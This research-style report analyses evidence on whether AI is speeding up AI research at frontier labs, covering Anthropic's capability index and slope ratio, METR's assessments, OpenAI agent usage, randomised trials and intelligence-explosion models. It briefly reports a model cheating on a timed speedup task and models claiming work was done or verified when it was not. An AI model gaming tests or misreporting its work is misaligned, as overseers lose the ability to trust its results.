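The company had previously relied on a set of research tasks, but every recent model passes them easily, so they can't show that a new model falls short. In one task, a model has to speed up the training of a small language model, and a fourfold speedup represents four to eight hours of skilled human work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that, in a re-run that fixed a hardware problem, Claude Opus 4 achieved a speedup of 4 times and Mythos Preview 61 times. In some of the original runs, Mythos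 Preview cheated by moving the computation outside the timed section, and Anthropic excluded those runs.

### How the slope ratio works

Anthropic's replacement is its own version of the ECI, which it calls the AECI. The AECI uses the same method to put models and benchmarks on one scale, but with different data. Anthropic uses about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public dataset, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

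Anthropic calculates the slope ratio from the best score of each of its own models, leaving out any model that did not beat all the earlier ones. It chooses a date when the trend might have changed, fits one straight line to the scores before that date and another to the scores after it, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 means scores are rising twice as fast as before.

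Anthropic tried three break dates, the releases of the three models before Mythos Preview, and found that the pace after the break was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the pace before it. The pace rises from 15.5 points a year to 28.8 with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the break at Claude Opus 4.6. The range from 1.86 to 4.3 reflects the choice of date and does not include the uncertainty from the choice of benchmarks.

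The ratio of 4.3 is very fragile because it depends mainly on two models released 61 days apart. Over that short a period, a one-point error in Mythos Preview's score changes the slope by 6 points a year and the ratio by about 0.4. When Anthropic recalculated the score in June, the score's 95% interval was 6.7 points wide. If Mythos Preview had been released a month later, the slope would have been about a third lower.

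The distance from the old trend is a more stable measure. Later in April, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above a trend line rising 13.6 points a year. The jump was equal to about five months of progress at the old rate.

The score itself has several weaknesses:

- Most of the benchmarks are too easy for Mythos Preview, so few of them help to fix its position. This problem has grown since then. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.
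- Few models have scores on both the internal and the public benchmarks, so the link between the two parts of the data is weak. AECI scores are not directly comparable with public ECI scores.
- A different but equally reasonable set of benchmarks could make the jump look larger or smaller. Anthropic considers this its greatest uncertainty. It used the benchmarks it normally tracks, which may favour the skills it works on most.

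Anthropic removed groups of benchmarks and models to see whether the ratio changed. It also recalculated the scale as it would have been at each earlier release, to check whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend when it came out. Anthropic describes the ratio as relatively stable in these checks, but concludes that the size of the bend varies significantly with the data and method. The direction of the change is more credible than any particular ratio.

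### Anthropic's case for human credit

Anthropic's main evidence comes from identifying the advances behind the gains and interviewing the people involved about how they made them. According to Anthropic, these people worked without significant help from the AI models of the time, which were from an earlier, less capable generation.

The public cannot check this, because Anthropic did not disclose what the advances were, when people made them or how much each contributed. Anthropic calls the interviews its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it can least substantiate in public. It says it gave external reviewers more detail, and the section it refers readers to names METR and Epoch AI, which both tested the model before release. The card does not report whether either organisation agreed that people deserved the credit.

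The interviews also don't rule out indirect help from AI. A researcher may have had the decisive idea alone but tested it sooner because AI wrote the code. If that happened across hundreds of experiments, AI could have made the advance happen sooner without contributing any of the ideas behind it.

Anthropic also notes that the slope ratio covers only finished work. Any AI help in building Mythos Preview came mostly from earlier models. Anthropic's staff began using an early version on 24 February, six weeks before the card came out, so a bend in the trend in April could provide almost no evidence of how much Mythos Preview itself would speed up research.

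Anthropic also surveyed its technical staff, who estimated that they got about 4 times as much done with Mythos Preview as with no AI (the geometric mean of their answers). Anthropic took this seriously but calculated that a gain of that size would speed up overall progress by less than a factor of 2, because researchers also need compute to test promising ideas at scale. It estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger.

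Suppose that the pace of progress is proportional to research output raised to some power e. If output must rise 40-fold to double the pace, then 40^e = 2, and e is about 0.19. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd expects a 1.6-fold productivity gain to speed up progress by a factor of about 1.2, which makes e about 0.39.

| | Implied e | Progress if output is 4 times higher | Output needed to double the pace |
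|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.19 | 1.3× | 40× |
| Todd | 0.39 | 1.7× | 6× |

A fourfold gain in output would leave the company far from its threshold with Anthropic's value, but close to it with Todd's. Todd doubts the fourfold figure, partly because METR once found that software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. He prefers Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of 1.6 times.

Anthropic's remaining argument is that staff initially overstated Mythos Preview's research contributions. In the first weeks of internal use, they credited the model with several major ones. Anthropic investigated each claim and found that the contribution was real, but smaller than people had thought or different in kind. Some apparent discoveries were reliable execution of an approach that a person had specified. In other cases, the full timeline made it unclear who deserved the credit. Anthropic acknowledges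 that it investigated only claims of success, so this check could not uncover contributions that nobody had noticed.

A smaller survey asked 18 people whether the model could replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. One thought it already could, and four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three more months of work on the tools around it. Even if the 18 were a random sample, four positive answers would be compatible with a true share from 6% to 48%. After its previous survey, Anthropic discussed the question further with respondents, and the numbers fell. It held no such follow-up discussions this time. In a May review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a similar staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, citing its small sample and the framing of its questions.

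Anthropic based its judgement that the model had not crossed the threshold mostly on the mistakes it saw in daily use. In one optimization job, Mythos Preview ran about 160 extra experiments, mostly repeats of identical code, and recorded an unusually fast time of 7.473 microseconds as its new best, although the typical time had stayed at about 7.58. The best agents in Prime Intellect's contest handled noise far better. An outside tester also gave an early version an unpublished machine-learning problem. The model rediscovered four of five key insights, work that would take an experienced engineer several days to a week, while Opus 4.6 had found only two. But it judged its own ideas poorly and drew overconfident conclusions.

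This evidence makes it unlikely that Mythos Preview could replace Anthropic's researchers. It is much weaker evidence about how much the model speeds up their work, because a model can make a team considerably faster without being able to replace anyone on it.

### An acceleration or a company catching up

It is also unclear whether the jump was an acceleration, and Todd concluded that it was too early to tell. Anthropic appeared to have made six months of progress in two months on its own index, but outsiders estimated that Mythos Preview's score on Epoch AI's public index was on trend.

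Todd guessed that the two indices contained different kinds of tests, with more agentic and coding work in Anthropic's. A reader disagreed, saying that the outsiders' chart used Anthropic's own scores, converted to the public scale. Its purpose was to compare Mythos Preview with models from OpenAI and Google. Todd had also heard that the converted score, about 161, was slightly too high because Anthropic had tied its scale to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Correcting this would bring the model even closer to the trend.

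The disagreement is therefore mostly about what to compare Mythos Preview with. The model was well ahead of the trend in Anthropic's earlier models, but roughly on the trend for the industry's best models. Todd notes that Anthropic had previously lagged on the public index, so it may just have caught up. If so, the jump doesn't imply that progress will be faster afterwards, regardless of who made the advances.

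METR later found the same pattern with more data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR calculated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but only 1.4 times as fast when it included every developer's models. METR's two explanations are that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make the comparison unfair to Anthropic.

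Todd considers a larger training run another likely cause. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as Anthropic's previous best model, which suggests that it was about five times larger. Cunningham and colleagues use a slope of 6.5 ECI points for each e-fold increase in compute, so five times as much compute would add about 10 points. If AECI points are of similar size, the larger run could explain a jump of 5.8 points without any improvement in the recipe. However, price is a poor guide to size, and Anthropic has not published the model's training compute.

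The models that followed fit this explanation fairly well. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, was only about one point above the old trend, and Claude Opus 4.8 was on it. A better training recipe should have helped these presumably smaller models as well, unless Anthropic had decided how to train them before it made the advances.

### Detecting a change in pace

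Anthropic based its slope test on the one in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. *A Rosetta Stone* used simulations to examine how soon benchmark scores would reveal a sudden doubling in the pace of AI progress. The paper's test detected the doubling within two to three months, but it had a false positive rate of 38%.

A rate that high makes a single alarm hard to interpret. If one period in ten contained a real doubling and the test caught every one, 1,000 periods would produce 100 correct alarms and 342 false ones, so fewer than a quarter of the alarms would be correct. Waiting for more models would give a more reliable answer but delay the warning that Anthropic's policy needs.

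Ho's team also applied the test to real models and found that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.95 in 2024. This is nearly the doubling that Anthropic's policy gives as an example, but AI systems were doing very little research at the time. An AI system was first credited in a speedrun record in late 2025. Reasoning models probably explain part of the change, although Todd reports that Epoch AI dates the faster trend to early 2024, and OpenAI didn't release the first reasoning model, o1, until that September.

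As the 2024 bend shows, detecting an acceleration does not identify its cause. Extra compute, human ideas and AI research can all make scores rise faster, and the rise looks the same in each case. Telling them apart requires records of how the work was done and how compute and staff grew over the same period.

Because of the bend, a baseline for normal progress that includes the slower years before 2024 would make almost any recent model look like an acceleration. METR's study of Anthropic uses a baseline from March 2024 to October 2025.

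### From Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2

The first indication of whether the jump would continue came on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released its next frontier model as Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which differ only in their safeguards. Anthropic gives Mythos 5 a score of 161.29 (interval 157.32 to 165.39), compared with 158.91 for the best version of Mythos Preview. That rise of 2.4 points in nine weeks is equivalent to about 14 points a year, almost the same as the pace before Mythos Preview.

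Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had raised the trend line once without making it steeper. It argued that if AI research had started to compound, Mythos 5 should have been further above the old line than its predecessor, and it was not. The intervals for the two scores overlap so much that the true pace could have been far higher or lower. Help from AI would also have been hard to detect, because staff had used Mythos Preview for only 15 weeks and had probably settled much of Mythos 5's recipe before it could contribute.

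The company also consulted internal measures of how much AI was speeding up its research. It published some of them elsewhere and withheld others for competitive reasons. It judged that AI was meaningfully accelerating the research, mostly in engineering, but that the speedup was "well short" of a sustained doubling. METR ran its own quick test on 38 difficult software tasks and found the results consistent with a model roughly on trend. It thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but said a more confident assessment would need more time and more information from Anthropic.

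Mistakes remained common. In a sample of 886 everyday uses, Anthropic found 41 in which the model stated an unverified guess as fact and 16 in which it reported work as done or verified when it wasn't.

In its July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic judged the model no more capable overall than Fable 5, so it learned little more about the trend from that model. In its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company considered the acceleration of its internal research in line with current trends.

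In the meantime, Anthropic had reworded the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the version in force since July. The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automated research is a plausible cause. Including expected progress partly solves the problem that benchmark trends describe only finished models. It is also easier to show that automated research is a plausible cause than to prove that it is a cause.

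METR's assessment in November was based on much better evidence than an outside benchmark test. Over eleven weeks, its staff interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in the baseline period, and would not have been surprised if the true ratio were 1.3 or 3. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

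*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers were also confident that faster growth in compute did not explain the acceleration. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but that other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Their estimate is compatible with Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview, since people may have caused the jump in April while AI drove more of the progress that came after it.

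The size of METR's estimate supports this reading. A year at 1.9 times the old pace adds about 11 months of progress, while the April jump was worth about five months. If that jump was a single step, something else must have supplied roughly half of the added progress.

If the estimate is right, training efficiency has improved much faster than before. Earlier in this report, we calculated that the industry's training compute grows about 4.5 times a year, which adds 9.8 points a year by Cunningham and colleagues' slope. At the old pace of 15.5 points a year, better recipes account for the remaining 5.7 points, an efficiency gain of about 2.4 times a year. At 1.9 times that pace, they account for 19.7 points, a gain of about 20 times a year. At 1.4 times that pace, the gain is about 6 times a year. These figures assume that Anthropic's compute grew at the industry's rate and that AECI and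 ECI points are equivalent. They also include gains from benchmark tuning and extra post-training compute, so the true efficiency gain is probably lower.

Outsiders cannot check METR's reasoning either. METR says Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models. The 80% figure is therefore a judgement rather than a measurement, though the people who made it saw more evidence than the public did.

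METR separately reviewed the company's August risk report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the mid-July models had posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which Anthropic intends as an early warning.

By then Anthropic had changed its language, saying in the document it filed before selling shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks the company has already met it. The answer depends largely on whether AI must double the pace by itself. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one. AI's contribution would then be less than a doubling, which would not meet the threshold as worded in April.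 The July wording, as Cotra summarises it, requires the overall pace to double and AI to be a plausible cause, so METR's estimate puts Anthropic almost exactly at the threshold.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, four days after METR published its estimate, and again decided that its model had not crossed the threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts the company's judgements on biological weapons and, tentatively, on misalignment, but rejects its decision on this threshold because of METR's findings.

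## How much AI speeds up research inside the companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September post about the company's own use of AI, reports that in mid-August coding agents in its research organisation did 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of human labour. Until June, the agents had done less work than the people. The ratio rose quickly, but it measures only the labour that goes into research, and training efficiency depends on the results of that research.

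### What OpenAI counted

OpenAI converted its agents' total running time into eight-hour workdays. An agent that runs day and night counts as three workdays a day, so one such agent per researcher would produce nearly the whole ratio. OpenAI did not weight the hours by what the agents achieved. Its "researchers" include everyone in the research organisation, such as managers and people who build infrastructure, and its figures cover most but not all agent use.

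The median researcher, ranked by agent use, used more than $600 of computation a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. METR assumes a junior AI researcher earns $150 an hour, or $1,200 a day. At that wage, the median researcher's agents cost about half as much as the researcher. OpenAI's real costs are probably lower than its prices, and staff who don't pay for tokens may use them freely.

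OpenAI also sorted the agents' output using Epoch AI's list of research tasks. In January, most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, especially technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. Researchers posted fewer requests for help in one of the main internal support channels, and one team stopped holding its help sessions because attendance had fallen. This evidence is limited, but the agents seem to have removed a delay in getting help.

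The agents' success rate also rose between January and July on tasks with a clear outcome, as judged by another AI system. But people still intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks of up to a few days under human direction.

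In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. The company's compute also grew a lot over that period, so it is unknown how much of the increase in experiments came from agents. OpenAI expects progress to grow more slowly than these measures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate take up more and more of people's time.

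### Very productive days on the Codex codebase

Outsiders can examine one piece of OpenAI's work directly because the code for its coding agent, Codex, is public. In a July 2026 study for Epoch AI, Jaeho Lee and Thomas Kwa looked for days on which a contributor finished more work than a person could do unaided. They judged each merged pull request (a set of changes accepted into the codebase) from 41 core contributors.

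Three AI models read the description and a sample of the code changes, then estimated how long one experienced engineer would need to produce the same result without AI. Lee and Kwa took the median of the three estimates, spread those hours evenly over the days when the contributor saved work on the change, and added up each person's hours for each day.

| Quarter | Contributor-days | Days with at least 12 hours of work | Days with at least 24 hours of work |
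|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

The headline comparison is between 2% in the second quarter of 2025 and 8% a year later. The 2% is only two days out of 101, so the later quarters of 2025 are a better baseline. The figure rose roughly eightfold or more from those quarters.

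An eightfold rise in extreme days can come from a much smaller rise in productivity, because a moderate shift in the whole distribution moves many days past a high threshold. If the daily hours follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which Lee and Kwa do not assume, the two columns of percentages are enough to calculate the rest of the distribution. The typical day then rises from about 4 hours of unaided work in late 2025 to about 6 in the spring of 2026, a factor of 1.5 to 1.7.

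Several other things could have produced part of the rise. The judges disagreed about how long a typical change would take, with the highest estimate 2.5 times the lowest, and nobody has checked their estimates against real working times on this codebase. If AI-written code is longer than it needs to be, they may overestimate the effort behind it. Hours are also counted on the day the work is saved, so an engineer who thinks for four days and saves everything on the fifth appears to do a week's work in a day, with or without AI. The project also changed as it grew, and the kind of work contributors took on may have changed too.

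Epoch AI points out that even perfect estimates would give only an upper limit on the time saved, because people without AI would have built less or built something simpler. Because Codex is a software product, faster work on it is evidence about engineering at OpenAI, not about the search for better training recipes.

### Why a randomised trial stopped working

The most reliable way to measure a speedup is to let people use AI on some tasks, chosen at random, and forbid it on the rest. METR did this with experienced open-source developers in early 2025 and found that tasks took 19% longer with AI (interval 2% to 39%). The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

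METR began a second trial that August with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

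METR considers the results unreliable and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers admitted to holding back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and others refused to take part. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. The data therefore lacked the tasks that AI speeds up most, and this problem will get worse as the tools improve. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, also made recruitment harder, and people who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long each task took.

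### The expenditure horizon

METR surveyed the remaining kinds of evidence in July 2026 and found a weakness in each. Most research benchmarks have no human baseline, or one that stops after 8 or 40 hours, and their problems are often simpler than work at a leading company. Staff surveys rely on people's impressions. Reports of discoveries made by AI leave out the failures. Faster growth in model scores, as with Mythos Preview, appears late and does not show what caused it.

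The expenditure horizon, which METR introduced in its speedrun study, is meant to avoid some of these weaknesses. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a problem with a single score that people have already worked hard to improve.
2. Estimate how much improvement a dollar of human labour buys from the current best solution.
3. Run an agent from the same starting point and record its best verified score as its spending on tokens and experiments rises.
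4. Find the budget at which the agent and the people would have achieved the same improvement.

The horizon is the budget above which people become a better buy than the agent. On the speedrun, two of the six models had a horizon of zero, and the other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300.

The method assumes that agents run out of ideas sooner than people do. METR explains this with an "apple-picking" model, in which an agent can reach only certain kinds of improvement. It finds those quickly and cheaply, then has little left to find. Running the agent a second time doesn't double the gain, because it looks for improvements in the same places. For the same reason, agents will have a shorter horizon on a problem that earlier agents have worked on.

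The money an agent saves can be less than its horizon. Suppose an agent finds a 1% improvement for $500 and nothing afterwards, while people would need $2,500 for the same 1%. Its horizon is $2,500, but a company that used the agent first and then switched back to people would save $2,000. If the agent's gains tail off gradually, the saving can be much smaller than the horizon. An agent that never falls behind people at any budget has no horizon. METR notes that if agents kept up with people in this way across all frontier AI research, that research would count as automated under many definitions.

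METR did not test agents working alongside people, which is how companies mostly use them, and its July results are already old. In observations dated 23 September, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, mainly because it did well on a budget version of the speedrun. METR still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

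### Gains in real training systems

Google has credited AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind (2025) introduced in May 2025, with a measured gain in training one of its main models. AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose changes to a program. An automatic test scores every version, and an evolutionary algorithm selects which versions to combine and change again. People supply the original program and the test.

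AlphaEvolve found a better way to split up large matrix multiplications in Google's Gemini models. This made one kernel, a small program that carries out a single operation on the chip, 23% faster. Gemini's total training time fell by 1% as a result, which implies that the kernel had taken up about a twentieth of it. AlphaEvolve also sped up an implementation of FlashAttention, a standard kernel for computing attention, by up to 32.5%. A better way of scheduling jobs in Google's data centres recovered 0.7% of the company's computing resources on average, according to Google Cloud.

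The faster Gemini kernel does the same job in less time, so the company gets more computation from its chips. This is not a gain in training efficiency if efficiency is measured by the number of operations. The 1% gain is also small, because a training recipe that improves threefold a year gains as much in just over three days. The saving in people's time may matter more, since Google DeepMind says AlphaEvolve cut this kind of kernel work from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments.

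A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the next generation of Google's AI chips. The system had proposed a circuit that was built into the chips, and in two days it found better rules for managing cached data, a job that had taken people months. The post has no newer figure for Gemini's training, but it reports that the payments company Klarna used the system to double the training speed of one of its largest transformer models while improving the model's quality.

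Klarna's factor of 2 is probably so much larger than Gemini's 1% because Google's engineers had already spent years tuning Gemini's training, while Klarna, a payments company, presumably had many more improvements left to find. Gains as large as Klarna's are therefore encouraging for companies that are behind, but they don't show how fast AI can improve a leading company's training recipe.

### The companies' own tests

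The starting point matters just as much in Anthropic's test of how much its models can speed up the training of a small language model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives average speedups of about 3 times for Claude Opus 4 and 52 times for Claude Mythos Preview, slightly lower than the re-run figures quoted earlier.

Mythos Preview did far better than a skilled person, who would make the code about 4 times faster in one working day. But code that can be made 52 times faster was slow to begin with, and no company's main training system is that inefficient. The test measures how well a model finds known kinds of improvement when many are available. On the speedrun, where people had already made most of these improvements, the best of METR's agents gained only about 1.5%.

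Anthropic has also tried to test models' research judgement. It collected 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed a model only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A second Claude model, which could see how the session ended, decided whether the person or the model had chosen better. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of the comparisons and Mythos Preview won 64%. Because Anthropic chose moments when the person had done badly, a score above 50% doesn't mean the model has better judgement than a researcher. The rise between models is more informative, although a Claude judge may favour Claude's reasoning.

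In the project on weak models supervising strong ones, Claude agents far outperformed human researchers. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. However, the method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. This is a serious problem for automated research on training recipes, because a frontier developer saves nothing with a recipe that works only on small models.

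In its July system card, Anthropic rated Claude Opus 5 about equal to Mythos 5 at AI research and not close to being able to substitute for its staff. In September, it still rated Mythos 5.1 well below its human researchers and engineers.

### From faster tasks to faster progress

Suppose AI makes half of a researcher's work four times faster and leaves the other half unchanged. A job that took 100 hours now takes 50 + 50/4 = 62.5 hours, so the researcher works 1.6 times as fast. Even if the first half took no time, the job would still take 50 hours, so the speedup could not exceed 2.

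Anthropic's staff estimated in March that they produced about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. On a fixed list of tasks, a gain that large would require AI to speed up more than three-quarters of the work, which means doing much more than writing code. If AI sped up 80% of the work, it would have to make that part 16 times faster.

The amount of code written has grown even more. By May 2026 Claude was writing over 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, and in the second quarter the typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. If coding was half the job and became 8 times faster, the fixed-list calculation gives an overall speedup of 1.8 times.

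Kwa (2026) argues for a higher figure, because people don't stick to a fixed list. When code becomes cheap, they write more of it and use it to get more research done. In the simplest version of this model, research output is

Y = (code)^β × (other work)^(1−β),

where β is the share of time that went into coding before AI. With β at one half, 8 times as much code and no change in other work, output rises by √8, or about 2.8.

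The overall gain hardly depends on whether extra code can replace other work. The gain is 2.75 if it can't and 3.07 if it can. If it can't, researchers will have moved time from coding to other work, so an eightfold rise in code means that AI made coding at least 23 times faster. If it can, they now spend nearly all their time coding, and the same rise requires coding to be only about 4 times faster.

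The quality of the code matters more. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.8 times as long as it needs to be, and AI helps most with the least important code, the gain falls to about 2. People also use AI to build things they would not have written by hand, and Kwa gives the example of a tool at METR that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks. On the other hand, the model assumes that AI gives no help with reading, planning or writing. Kwa settles on about 2.5 and notes that colleagues at METR disagree. The eightfold figure also covers everyone who contributes code at Anthropic, and researchers may differ from the rest.

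Research progress depends on compute for experiments as well as on labour, but how much it depends on compute is disputed. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute fixed, the researcher who works 1.6 times as fast then makes progress only 1.3 times as fast. Anthropic's April estimate implies a labour exponent of only 0.19, as calculated earlier.

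| Estimate | Gain in research output | Gain in pace, exponent 0.55 | Gain in pace, exponent 0.19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the work 4 times faster | 1.6× | 1.3× | 1.1× |
| Half the work 8 times faster | 1.8× | 1.4× | 1.1× |
| Kwa's central estimate | 2.5× | 1.7× | 1.2× |
| Kwa's simplest model | 2.8× | 1.8× | 1.2× |
| Anthropic's staff survey | 4× | 2.1× | 1.3× |

If training efficiency would normally triple in a year, it would rise by a factor of about 4.2 (3^1.3) with progress 1.3 times as fast, and about 7.2 (3^1.8) with progress 1.8 times as fast.

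Evidence on the importance of compute is mixed. A leading speedrun contestant told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute", which is plausible because each training run takes only two minutes. Compute seems to be more of a bottleneck at large companies. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons in August, the number of chips used for reinforcement learning on those models fell by 59% in a week. Researchers made up about 85% of the drop by moving other models onto the chips, so they evidently had plenty of experiments waiting.

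METR's estimate of Anthropic's overall pace provides a rough test of the two exponents. The central figure is 1.9, and Bot Mutiny gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If AI caused 80% of the increase, it multiplied the pace by about 1.6. The exponent of 0.55 would then require a 2.4-fold gain in research output, which is very close to Kwa's central estimate, while the exponent of 0.19 would require a 12-fold gain, which nobody has claimed. METR also gives a lower figure of 1.4, which includes other developers' models. If AI's share of that increase is the same, AI multiplied the pace by 1.3, and the exponent of 0.19 requires a fourfold gain, which is what Anthropic's staff reported.

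Anthropic's later estimates are hard to reconcile with its own low exponent. In a public report in August, it said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version of the report had a central estimate just below 2, which the company thought more likely too high than too low, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. If these figures refer to the pace of progress, an exponent of 0.19 would mean that AI had made Anthropic's researchers about 35 times as productive. Greenblatt's exponent would mean about 3.4 times, a little less than the staff estimated in March.

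## What would follow if AI did most of the research

People still direct the research in all these measurements, so its pace depends partly on how many people a company employs. If AI systems did all the research, the supply of researchers would depend on the software they were improving. More efficient software lets the same chips run more copies of a model, and the extra copies can look for further improvements. Forecasters call the runaway version of this loop a software intelligence explosion, where "software" means everything except the chips, including training data. Whether the loop runs away depends mainly on the returns to research, r, and published estimates of r fall on both sides of the critical value.

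### How the loop speeds up or dies out

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate the feedback loop with a toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The model starts with one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. Each later doubling takes more papers because improvements get harder to find. If the second doubling takes 6 papers and the third takes 18, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the second takes only 3 papers and the third 4.5, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. If that pattern continues, infinitely many doublings fit into 8 months.

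The workforce doubles each time, so progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last. This is where r comes in. It is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once, which makes efficiency proportional to cumulative effort raised to the power r. Doubling efficiency then means multiplying cumulative effort by 2^(1/r), and each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. With twice as many researchers to do it, each doubling takes

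2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. At r = 1 the exponent is zero and every doubling takes the same time. Above 1 the doublings get shorter, and below 1 they get longer.

The table assumes that the first doubling takes a month and that the number of chips never changes.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | First five doublings (days) | Efficiency gain after six months | Efficiency gain after a year |
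|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 | 14× | 46× |
| 1 | 1.00 | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 64× | 4,096× |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 30, 27, 24, 22, 19 | 590× | infinite after 9.2 months |
| 3 | 0.63 | 30, 19, 12, 8, 5 | infinite after 2.7 months | |

The formula stops being usable where it gives infinities, because there must be some limit to what a fixed number of chips can do. As software approached that limit, r would fall towards zero. Eth and Davidson see no reason why the first AI systems able to do all the research should be close to the limit. They note that such systems will probably need far more computation to train than a human brain uses while growing up, which suggests a lot of room for improvement.

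The starting speed matters almost as much as r. Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency was doubling about every six months in early 2025. They guess that full automation would cut this to a month or two, because the chips that train a leading model can then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and soon millions. This jump doesn't depend on r. Even at r = 0.7, where progress slows from the first day, efficiency would rise 46-fold in the first year and fourfold in the second, when growth would be back to its pace before automation.

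Behind the formula is an equation that the economist Chad Jones introduced in 1995 to describe productivity growth:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ.

Here A is efficiency, I is research effort at a given moment, and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as A rises, and λ measures how much faster progress goes with more researchers. The returns to research are r = λ/β. If the researchers are AI systems on a fixed number of chips, I is proportional to A, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β). The growth rate then rises over time only if λ is greater than β, which again means that r is greater than 1.

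The table assumes λ = 1, so twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If researchers get in one another's way and λ is 0.5, the threshold stays the same, but progress speeds up or slows down more gradually. At r = 1.2, each doubling would then take 6% less time than the last, instead of 11% less.

### Estimates of r

When effort and efficiency both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) compared this shortcut with more careful statistical methods in several fields of software.

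| Field | Central estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (amount of experience needed) | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |

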